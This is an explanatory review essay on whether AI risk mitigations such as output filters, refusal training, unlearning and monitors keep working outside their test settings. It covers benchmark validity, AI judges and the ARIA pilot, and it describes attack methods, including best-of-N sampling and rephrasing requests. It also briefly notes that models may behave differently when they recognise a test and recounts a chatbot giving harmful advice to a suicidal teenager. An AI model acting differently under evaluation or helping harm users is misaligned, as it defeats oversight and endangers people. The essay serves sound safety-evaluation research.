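# Can AI risk mitigations be shown to work outside the settings where they were developed?

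## What does it mean for a mitigation to work, and to work elsewhere?

An AI risk mitigation is an action meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. A developer may remove dangerous material from the data a model learns from, train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a second program that blocks harmful answers. A hospital may have a doctor check what the system recommends. People usually test a mitigation in one place, with one model and one group of users, and then rely on it in many others. Whether the test result still holds in those other settings is a question of evidence and inference that medicine, education and social policy struggled with before AI.

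*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". Read strictly, this excludes any action that reduces neither, but in practice people call an action a mitigation before they know whether it works. The paper gathers 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025. Its database has an identifier, a name and a description for each, but no column for a measured effect. Some of these proposed mitigations surely work, but nobody can tell which from the database.

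Mitigations act at different levels. A developer can remove texts on growing dangerous pathogens from the training data. It can also fine-tune the model itself (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) to decline to help with such work. In the system around the model, a filter can check each answer and block harmful ones before the user sees them. At the institutional level, a company can vet customers before giving them access.

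*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review, arranges mitigations in a similar order, from data outwards. The order comes from safety engineering, where the rule is to design the hazard out first, put guards around whatever remains, and rely on instructions last. The rule is based on the assumption that safety measures inherent in the product will probably keep working wherever the product is used, while guards fail or people get round them, and users ignore instructions.

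That assumption is good for a power saw but much shakier for AI models. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering training data can robustly keep a model from acquiring complex scientific knowledge, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity. They also describe "machine unlearning", training meant to delete a capability from a finished model. It suppresses the capability in most situations, but a determined user can restore it with the right prompt or a little more training. So the level at which a mitigation acts is not enough to show whether it will work elsewhere, and that has to be checked.

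### Working in one setting

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company runs a chat assistant in English and tests a filter on single-turn chats (one question and one answer). With the filter, 0.5% of the answers are harmful, compared with 2% without it. The 2% is the baseline, the rate of harm in the same setting without the mitigation. The setting is the combination of model, users, tasks, language, tools, institution and time in which the filter operates.

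Anyone who concludes from this that the filter works accepts two separate claims: that the filter caused the drop, and that the drop was in harm.

Internal validity concerns whether the filter caused the fall. Suppose the company measured the 2% in March, switched the filter on in April and measured the 0.5% in May. It may also have updated the model in that time. School holidays may have changed who was writing, or fewer people may have been using a trick for provoking bad answers. Any of these could have lowered the rate without the filter. The company can rule them out by taking one fixed batch of answers and counting the harmful ones before and after filtering, though this misses what people do when the filter blocks them, which is often to rephrase the request. Randomly assigning live conversations to "filter" or "no filter" captures that reaction too, but leaves some users unprotected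 during the test.

The claim that harm fell depends on construct validity, which here means whether the count of harmful answers reflects the harm itself. The count is a proxy, used because it is easier to measure than harm, and it depends on how a person or program decided which answers were harmful. Suppose a program looked for words on a list, and the filter's developers worked from the same list. The measured rate will fall whether or not the danger does, because an answer that explains in bland language how to hurt somebody gets past both the program and the filter. Even an accurate count can mislead, because if most of the 2% are insults and a few answers are dangerous, a filter that stops only insults could produce the whole improvement.

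In its measurement guidance, *Measure*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "internal validity" to mean that other factors do not influence the relationship being tested, and "construct validity" to mean that the test measures the concept it is meant to measure.

### Relative and absolute reduction

The two standard measures of the filter's effect are the absolute and relative reductions. If *b* is the baseline rate and *m* is the rate with the mitigation in place, the absolute reduction is *b* − *m*, here 2% − 0.5% = 1.5 percentage points. The relative reduction is (*b* − *m*)/*b*, here 1.5/2 = 75%. The absolute reduction equals the baseline multiplied by the relative reduction, so the same relative reduction can produce a large or very small absolute reduction, depending on the baseline.

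An assistant that answers questions about train timetables might have a baseline harm rate of 0.02%. If the filter again removes 75% of the harm, the rate falls to 0.005%, an absolute reduction of 0.015 percentage points. A service where many users actively try to extract harmful material might have a baseline of 20%.

| Setting | Rate without filter | Rate with filter | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Harmful answers prevented per million |
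|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable assistant | 0.02% | 0.005% | 75% | 0.015 points | 150 |
| English single-turn chat | 2% | 0.5% | 75% | 1.5 points | 15,000 |
| Service under heavy misuse | 20% | 5% | 75% | 15 points | 150,000 |

The filter does not block fewer harmless answers when harmful ones are rarer. Suppose it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers. In the English chat, users lose 9,800 good answers per million and the filter prevents 15,000 harmful ones, which many companies would accept. On the timetable assistant, users lose about 10,000 good answers per million and the filter prevents only 150 harmful ones. The relative effect is the same in both settings, but a sensible operator might still switch the filter off on the timetable assistant. Under heavy misuse, the filter prevents far more harm than in any other setting, but 5% of answers are still harmful, which is a higher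 rate than in the English chat with no filter.

Saying that a mitigation's effect "carries over" is ambiguous unless we specify what should stay the same. It could be the direction of the change, the relative reduction, the absolute reduction, or a remaining rate below some tolerable level. When baselines differ, the relative and absolute reductions cannot both stay the same. For example, no filter can remove 1.5 points of harm from a service that has only 0.02 points.

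The relative reduction seems more likely to be stable across settings, because for a filter that only blocks answers, it is the share of harmful answers caught. But that share still depends on what kinds of harmful answers occur. If a filter stops nearly all crude abuse but hardly any subtle bad advice, the same filter will show a large relative reduction where most harmful answers are abuse and a small one where most are bad advice.

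### How settings differ

External validity, or generalisability, is whether an effect holds in settings other than the one tested. The source setting is where the effect was tested, and the target setting is where people intend to rely on the result.

Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist who wrote about evaluating social programmes, described any study by its units, treatments, outcomes and settings. He distinguished those the study had sampled from those to which someone later wanted to apply its results. In the filter test, the units are conversations, the treatment is the filter at a particular threshold, the outcome is the count of harmful answers, and the setting (in Cronbach's narrower sense) is one company's English chat product in one season.

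His scheme is a useful starting point because it covers changes that the phrase "new settings" tends to obscure. An operator who loosens the threshold after customers complain is using a different treatment, even if its name stays the same. A regulator who cares about injuries rather than answers is interested in a different outcome.

For AI, the units and settings need to be divided more finely. A filter developed on one model's answers may be used on another model that writes in a different style, or may be missing altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, describes the extreme case, in which a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download. Safeguards then become easier to remove, and people can run the model where nobody monitors it.

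Users and tasks change as well. Ziosi and colleagues object that developers evaluate many controls on short interactions, while the most severe harms can develop gradually. Their example is a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The teenager's chats with ChatGPT, spread over months and many separate conversations, contained harmful advice and, by the account they cite, 1,275 mentions of suicide by the model. A safeguard that checked each answer separately could score well on single-turn tests and still miss a harm that builds up over months.

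Language and tools also matter. Ziosi and colleagues report that models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text. A model that can send email or run code may cause harm through its actions, which a filter on answers does not cover.

Monitoring software, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, mainly detects and escalates problems, and its value depends on whether an alert leads to a timely response such as human review or restricted access. The same monitor could prevent much more harm in a company with a night shift to respond to alerts than in one where alerts go to an inbox nobody reads.

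A mitigation may also stop working as time passes. NIST uses the word "drift" for when the world changes in ways that mean a system no longer meets the assumptions of its design. If a filter passed its test in English in March, that result strictly applies only to March.

Settings also differ in whether someone is trying to defeat the mitigation. An attacker, unlike an ordinary user, would choose Swahili because the filter is weak there, and would keep trying languages and phrasings until one got through. Average performance on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well the filter withstands that search. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on seven companies' production models, all of which had some kind of safety measures.

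### One target, or all of them

The claim that a filter works is much broader than the claim that it works for Swahili customer service at one bank, but people often offer the same evidence for both.

Naming the target setting makes it clear what would show the claim to be wrong. The bank can run the filter on its own conversations and count how often it works. If it can't, it can ask which differences between its setting and the source setting would change the effect. An effect is transportable if one can calculate it for the target from source data and stated assumptions. The claim still goes beyond the data, because the bank wants protection next year but can only test the filter this year.

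A claim about all settings has no such boundary. No finite number of successes can prove it, though a single failure would refute it. Even with only three possibilities each for model, users, task, language, tools, institution, time and opponent, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and next year's models and tools will add more.

An intermediate claim is that a mitigation works across a stated range of settings, such as single-turn chat with a given model in twenty named languages. A tester can sample from that range and infer something about the rest of it. Most claims of generality worth taking seriously are probably claims about a limited range, though they leave the range unstated.

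NIST leans towards the named target. Its guidance describes current AI systems as brittle and dependent on the context of their development, and concludes that organisations will need local evaluations and continuous monitoring. That seems right but incomplete. It leaves the testing and monitoring to the user of the system, who may have no testing staff, and for some harms a local trial is a dangerous way to learn that a safeguard has failed.

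The developers of general-purpose models have the opposite problem: they have the staff but cannot specify their target settings. Bengio and colleagues observe that use across so many sectors makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult. They also describe information sharing between developers and deployers as fragmented. As a result, the developer has to make the broad claim, while the deployer, who could check a narrow one, may never see the developer's evidence.

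### The state of the evidence

Release decisions already depend on claims that mitigations will work outside the settings where they were developed. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons, but released the models with additional safeguards. The case for such a release depends on how strong the evidence is that the safeguards will work with real users, and before release that evidence comes only from tests.

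The best-known official request for evidence about this is MEASURE 2.5 in NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). It calls for organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, and to document the limits on how well it generalises beyond the conditions in which it was developed. MEASURE 1.2 covers regular assessment of how effective existing controls are, and the suggested actions under MEASURE 2.3 include documenting how the test setting differs from the place of deployment.

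An organisation can meet the documentation requirement in MEASURE 2.5 just by writing "not tested outside English". The measure applies to the AI system as a whole, so an organisation could report the system's overall accuracy in ten countries without measuring what its filter contributes in any of them.

NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those instructions concerns generalisability. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework*, 2026). NIST will update the accompanying guidance after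 the framework.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management practices "remains limited". They attribute this to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring, which leaves outsiders unable to judge how much the practices reduce risk or how consistently companies apply them. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk after release. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had already noted that mitigations vary in effectiveness between deployment contexts, and that there are few shared metrics for their real-world performance.

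The filter example suggests another reason for the shortage. Once a company has switched a filter on for everybody, it no longer observes the baseline, which is what would have happened without the filter. The company needs that figure to calculate either the relative or the absolute reduction. It can't simply use the number of things the filter blocked, because some users would have behaved differently without the filter.

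Ziosi and colleagues assess the controls one at a time rather than giving a single verdict, and their findings are mostly discouraging. Unlearning can be reversed. Methods that steer a model while it runs are "brittle" and have yet to provide meaningful assurance of safety. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, depends on the testers' skill and regularly misses failures that appear after release.

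The two reviews agree, but they are not independent, because Stephen Casper, Malcolm Murray, Jessica Newman and Patricia Paskov worked on both. A lack of evidence that controls work in use is also not evidence that they fail. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks meant to get harmful output from a model have become harder to carry out, although users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

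## Does the test measure the harm that matters?

Most of the evidence on mitigations consists of test scores, and a mitigation can improve its score in every setting without preventing any harm. Suppose a test counts how many questions a model answers from a fixed list of forbidden ones. If the answers would hurt nobody, training the model to refuse those questions will improve the score in English, in Swahili and in every product built on the model, without making anyone safer.

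Some prompts used to test for policy violations do not clearly violate the policy. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 prompts that another team had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activity, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. The other team had reported that attacks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

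### From the score to the harm

A mitigation that improves a test score prevents real-world harm only if it also improves what the model writes in real use, the better output changes what users do, and that change leads to less harm.

The score reflects what the model writes in use only if the test prompts resemble what people send and whoever scores the answers can tell harmful ones from harmless ones. The model also has to behave the same way in the test as in use, which it may not do if it recognises the test.

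The output then has to affect what the user does. If the model refuses a request but the user finds the same instructions with one web search, the safeguard has changed only the output. Sometimes the model does give a harmful answer, but the user can't follow it or doesn't believe it.

Finally, the action must have a real chance of hurting someone. A person who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice may be ill within the hour, but someone who tries to grow a pathogen will most likely fail for lack of skill, with or without instructions.

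In a simple model, the number of injuries prevented is the product of three numbers: the harmful answers prevented, the share of those answers that users would have acted on, and the share of those actions that would have injured someone. The filter in the English chat example prevented 15,000 harmful answers per million. If users would have acted on one in 100 of them, and one in 1,000 of those actions would have caused an injury, the filter prevents 0.15 injuries per million answers. On a service where worried people ask about medicines, the shares might be one in ten and one in 50. With the same score, the filter would then prevent 30 injuries per million answers, 200 times as many. These shares are invented, and a company that has only the filter's score would also have to guess them.

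### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood pressure or tumour size that stand in for what patients care about, usually because they change sooner. In the best-known failure, doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients who had many of them died more often. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took about 1,500 patients in whom the drugs did suppress the irregular beats and randomly assigned them to one of two such drugs or a placebo. The drugs increased deaths. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

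In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate: a test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect. Once we know a patient's value on the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. In the terms used for AI mitigations, this is

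P(harm | score, mitigation) = P(harm | score).

A refusal score may not capture a mitigation's whole effect on harm. Suppose two models both refuse 95% of the prompts in a test. One developer removed the dangerous material from the training data, and the other trained the model on prompts very like those in the test. Anyone estimating the harm from these models would want to know which method each developer used, even though the scores are the same. The score might still predict harm quite well among models that nobody had trained for the test, so a strong correlation between score and harm doesn't show that the score captures the whole effect.

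A measure also meets the criterion only for a particular treatment in a particular population. A refusal score might be a good surrogate among teenagers who ask one careless question and give up when the model declines. The same score could be a poor guide to harm among people who rephrase until something works, because refusing their first request doesn't prevent the action. Checking this in a new setting requires data on the harm itself, with and without the mitigation. Medical researchers can sometimes get such data from past trials that recorded both the surrogate and deaths. AI developers rarely have them, and nobody wants the worst harms to happen so that they can be measured.

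### What benchmarks measure

Most proxies for harm from language models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts read the papers that remained.

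About half of the 445 papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

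A benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. The review also covers academic conferences, so it misses the tests that companies build for their own release decisions. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. Coding the papers also took judgement, and agreement on the 46 papers that two people read was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

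In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and kept 48 for the main analysis. They reasoned that two tests that both measure refusal should rank the models in roughly the same order. Capability tests with the same label mostly did, but among safety tests labelled refusal, bias or detection of unsafe content, the correlations varied widely and were often near zero or negative.

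In one question from BBQ, one of the bias tests, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. A developer could therefore improve a model's reasoning and report less bias without changing how the model treats job applicants.

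Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made. Safety concepts may have several dimensions, and a model that refuses to write malware might still help a stalker. This is a fair defence of the individual tests, but it makes generalising harder, because an improvement on one refusal benchmark is then weak evidence of an improvement on another. The study also compares models rather than mitigations, so its correlations don't show whether two tests that rank models differently would both respond to the same safety training.

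### Comparing attack success rates

Developers often report a mitigation's effect as a fall in the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an attacker what they asked for. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they are meant to measure, and if each rate validly measures its own quantity.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a bad comparison comes from a paper that introduced a new attack method. The new method succeeded on 89% of prompts, while an established method succeeded on 31%. But the new method drew 392 answers to each prompt and kept the most promising one, while the established method drew a single answer. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat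 a different set of harmful prompts with no attack method, trying each prompt 50 times at a very random setting. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the prompts.

The same arithmetic applies to mitigations. Suppose a safeguard cuts an attacker's chance of success on each try from 10% to 1%, and the tries are independent.

| Tries per request | Success without safeguard | Success with safeguard | Relative reduction |
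|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39.5% | 60% |
| 392 | nearly 100% | 98% | 2% |

Each of the three reductions is correct for a different attacker. A developer who tests a safeguard with one try per request will get very different results from a customer whose users try fifty times, even if the safeguard works identically for both.

### When the judge is also a model

Somebody has to decide whether each answer is harmful. People are slow and expensive, so testers often give the job to a second language model, an AI judge. It makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. If *h* is the true rate of harmful answers, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then the expected measured rate is

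*t* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally unsafe systems look different. In their example, both systems give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while the figures for the second system are 90% and 30%. As a result, it labels 46% of the first system's answers harmful and 60% of the second's. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough.

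A judge with constant error rates can still make a stable effect look unstable. Suppose the filter from the earlier example removes 75% of harmful answers in every setting, and a fairly good judge correctly flags 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

| Setting | True relative reduction | Measured rate without filter | Measured rate with filter | Measured relative reduction |
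|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable assistant | 75% | 2.018% | 2.004% | 0.7% |
| English single-turn chat | 75% | 3.76% | 2.44% | 35% |
| Service under heavy misuse | 75% | 19.6% | 6.4% | 67% |

Almost everything the judge flags on the timetable assistant is harmless, so the filter seems to do nothing there. A company that saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the filter doesn't work in new settings.

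In practice, a judge's error rates do change between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for a harmful one, but seldom made this mistake with other models. Safety training could also change the error rates. If it teaches a model to discuss a dangerous request at length before declining, the judge may make more mistakes after the training than before, and part of the measured effect will then come from those additional mistakes.

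A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them, since the true rate is (measured rate − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). For the English chat without the filter, (3.76% − 2%)/0.88 gives the true rate of 2%. To estimate *t* and *f*, people have to label a sample of answers in each new setting, both with and without the mitigation. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, and say that studies rarely do.

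Using several benchmarks doesn't solve the problem if the same kind of judge scores them all. Desai and colleagues tried to predict which benchmarks would rank models alike. Knowing that two benchmarks both used an AI judge improved the predictions, but knowing that they shared a concept didn't improve them further. Safety tests may therefore agree partly because they use the same kind of judge.

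### Three levels of testing in ARIA

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tries to narrow the gap between test scores and harm. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of evaluation that use the same tasks. Model testing uses prepared prompts to confirm what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to break its guardrails, the rules about what it may and may not reveal. In field testing, people use it as they ordinarily would. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot for three scenarios: discussing a TV series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a diet, and planning a trip.

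Each level of testing provides different evidence. Prepared prompts are easy to run and repeat, but the pilot had only three for the TV scenario and eight for meals. Red teaming finds failures that no one anticipated, but field testing is needed to show how often they happen to ordinary users. The pilot also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, so an application could not score well just by refusing everything.

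For one application in each scenario, NIST (2025) published example scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier.

| Level | Trip planner | TV spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, but the order of the test levels differs from one application to the next. The meal planner looks worst on the prepared prompts used in model testing and best in ordinary use, while the TV application looks best on the prepared prompts and worst in ordinary use. The model-testing score alone could therefore have made an application look either better or worse than it was in ordinary use. With three examples and no margins of error, this is more an illustration than a finding.

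The pilot also didn't measure harm directly. Field testers rated how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but didn't have to cook or eat it. In the TV scenario, NIST used plot spoilers as a proxy for private or dangerous information. The pilot didn't test the assumption that an application that withholds the end of a series would also withhold instructions for making a weapon.

### Randomised trials with users

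Researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system, then measure what they achieve. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects 33 guidelines for such trials under five principles. Four are construct, internal, external and statistical validity. The fifth is transparency, so that others can check and repeat the work.

Some of the guidelines address problems that drug trials don't have. People in the control group can open a chatbot on their own phones, so researchers must monitor what participants use. Companies update models without notice, so researchers should fix the version. Both groups need the same interface apart from the AI, or a difference in results might come from a better-designed screen. The guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. They also recommend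 stating each finding for a specific population, task, form of AI access, comparison and period, and treating broader claims as needing more evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how far test scores can be from physical outcomes. The trial measured a risk, not a mitigation. Language models had outscored experts on written tests of biology and laboratory troubleshooting, which raised the fear that they could help novices make viruses. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together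 model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

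The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), which is suggestive but far from the 0.005 in the guidelines. That group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the success rate with the models was, on average, about 1.4 times the rate without them, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably gave a modest benefit.

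Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. For example, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants also may not have used the models effectively. 40% never uploaded an image, though using a model more didn't predict success in cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

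The result is narrow. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the set changed partway through, as GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Newer models or more practised users could do better, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder.

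The trial suggests that how much harm a safeguard prevents depends on who is using the model. The AI group used models with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off. A third group with the classifiers on would have tested a mitigation, but even a perfect classifier could hardly have lowered the AI group's 5.2% success rate, because it was no higher than the rate without AI. The same classifier, with the same test score, might prevent far more harm if the users were trained biologists who could already do the laboratory work and needed only the missing information.

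## What allows a result from one setting to be applied to another?

The virus trial did not include trained biologists. Predicting that a safety classifier would prevent more harm among them than among novices is therefore extrapolation, which means applying a result to a setting that did not produce it. The prediction may well be right, but it depends on a belief about what biologists lack, which the trial didn't test.

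Researchers disagree about what counts as successful extrapolation. In a 2002 book, William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell ask whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adopts their framework. The economist Charles Manski, quoted by Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) in *External Validity*, has a stricter definition, which requires the treatment group in the experiment to have the same distribution of outcomes as people would have in the actual programme. The filter that removes 75% of harmful answers both in English chat and under heavy misuse meets the first definition but not Manski's, because the remaining rate of harm is ten times as high under heavy misuse as in English chat.

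A large test can still cover little of the four kinds of variation. A developer that runs 10,000 English prompts through one model has sampled many prompts, but only one model and one language. The large number of prompts supports a claim about other prompts of the same kind, but adds no support for a claim about other models.

### Mechanisms and supporting conditions

In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good randomised trial can establish that the policy worked somewhere, but concluding that it will work for us also requires knowledge that no trial provides by itself.

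Her main example is a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, that combined extra food for children with lessons for mothers. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited between half and three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. A project in Bangladesh copied the design. Save the Children UK reported that after six years, malnutrition was as common in the project areas as elsewhere, even though carers in the project areas knew more about nutrition.

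Many families in Bangladesh gave the child the project's food instead of its usual share, which went to someone else. The project taught mothers about nutrition, but in rural areas men did the shopping, and in a sizeable minority of households the mother-in-law ran the women's side of the home. Cartwright thinks the two countries may well have shared the principle that a child eats better if it gets extra food and if the person who controls the family's food learns about nutrition and puts the child first. Mothers in Tamil Nadu fitted that description but many in Bangladesh did not, so copying the programme did not reproduce what had made it work.

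A filter that works in a chat window can fail on a model that runs code, because the filter reads the model's answer only after the code has run.

Cartwright writes the causal principle behind a trial as

*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *W*.

*Y* is the outcome for one person, *X* is the policy, *W* is the contribution of other causes, *a* is a starting level, and *b* is how much the policy does for that person. If researchers assign the policy at random, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes equals the average of *b* times the difference in *X* between them. Cartwright argues that *b* stands for all the supporting conditions without which the policy does nothing, and that these vary from person to person. Even if the same equation holds elsewhere, the average effect will be the same only if each combination of those conditions is equally common there, or by coincidence. She expects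 that to be rare.

She also thinks it is wasteful to look for a target with the same mix of conditions as the trial, since the trial's average includes people for whom the policy did little or made things worse. She thinks it is better to aim for the conditions in which the policy does the most. For example, a bank that knows its filter fails in long chats could end each chat after a few turns.

Cartwright (2011) allows that a collection of successes can support applying a result elsewhere without identifying the mechanism, given many cases from varied places, a reason to think the property carries over, and an account of how far it does. One good experiment is enough to establish the charge of all electrons, but many causal effects depend on interactions among whatever else is present, so even a long run of successes may be a poor guide to what will happen in the next place.

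This standard is hard to meet for AI, where a developer may know that safety training changed a model's answers without knowing what it changed inside the model. *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), also by Cartwright, requires evidence only that the policy can play the same causal role in both places and that some people in the new place have a complete set of the supporting conditions. Such evidence would show that the policy can help somebody there, but not how many people.

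### The extrapolator's circle

Checking those two facts requires studying the target, and a researcher may learn so much about it that the original trial is no longer needed. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes this problem, which the philosopher Daniel Steel discussed in a 2008 book as the "extrapolator's circle". Suppose a policy *X* reduces harm *Y* in the source setting by changing an intermediate factor *Z*. To test whether the same mechanism operates in the target, a researcher could check that *X* changes *Z* there and that *Z* changes *Y*. But the researcher would then know that *X* affects *Y* in the target without using the source result. A useful method of extrapolation therefore has to work with partial knowledge of the target.

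Steel proposes comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the mechanism in the source setting, then compares it with the target setting only at a late stage that any effect must pass through. His example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers used human cell cultures to help compare how animals and humans process the toxin. If exposure produces the same late stage in both, any earlier differences between the species have not blocked the effect, so researchers don't have to trace the whole human pathway.

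Khosrowi accepts the method but doubts that it will help with most policies. In the aflatoxin case, the exposure and the cancers had already happened, and researchers only had to work out whether one had caused the other. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of an intervention the target population has never had. If nobody in a region owns a bed net, researchers cannot observe whether people there would hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. Khosrowi suggests checking parts of the mechanism separately. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, and they can ask people what they would do with a net, though people may answer wrongly or strategically. Neither check measures the effect on malaria, so researchers still need the original trial.

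*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Sean Trott's review of Steel's book, applies the idea to research on language models. He sees many of the difficulties in that research as questions about the limits of extrapolation. The circle is probably less of a problem for filters than for bed nets. A bank can run a new filter on last month's conversations at little cost and without affecting anyone. It then knows what the filter would have blocked, and needs the source trial only to learn what people do after being blocked. This test is less useful if the harm is so rare that last month's conversations contain none of it, or if the bank plans to use a model that doesn't exist yet.

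### The transport formula

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim complain that the literature on external validity consists mostly of "threats", or explanations of what may go wrong. Researchers look prudent when they list threats but invite criticism when they state an assumption. Pearl and Bareinboim work out which assumptions, if true, would let someone calculate the effect in a new setting.

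In their simplest example, researchers have run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, then

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*).

Here *y* is the outcome, *x* is the treatment, and *z* is the characteristic whose distribution differs between the settings, in this case age. P denotes probabilities in the source and P\* probabilities in the target. do(*x*) means that someone set the treatment to *x*, as in an experiment, rather than observing who happened to have it. P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) is the chance of the outcome among treated people of age *z* in the Los Angeles trial, P\*(*z*) is the share of New Yorkers of that age, and Σ_z is the sum over all ages. The left-hand side is the chance of the outcome in New York if everyone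 there had the treatment.

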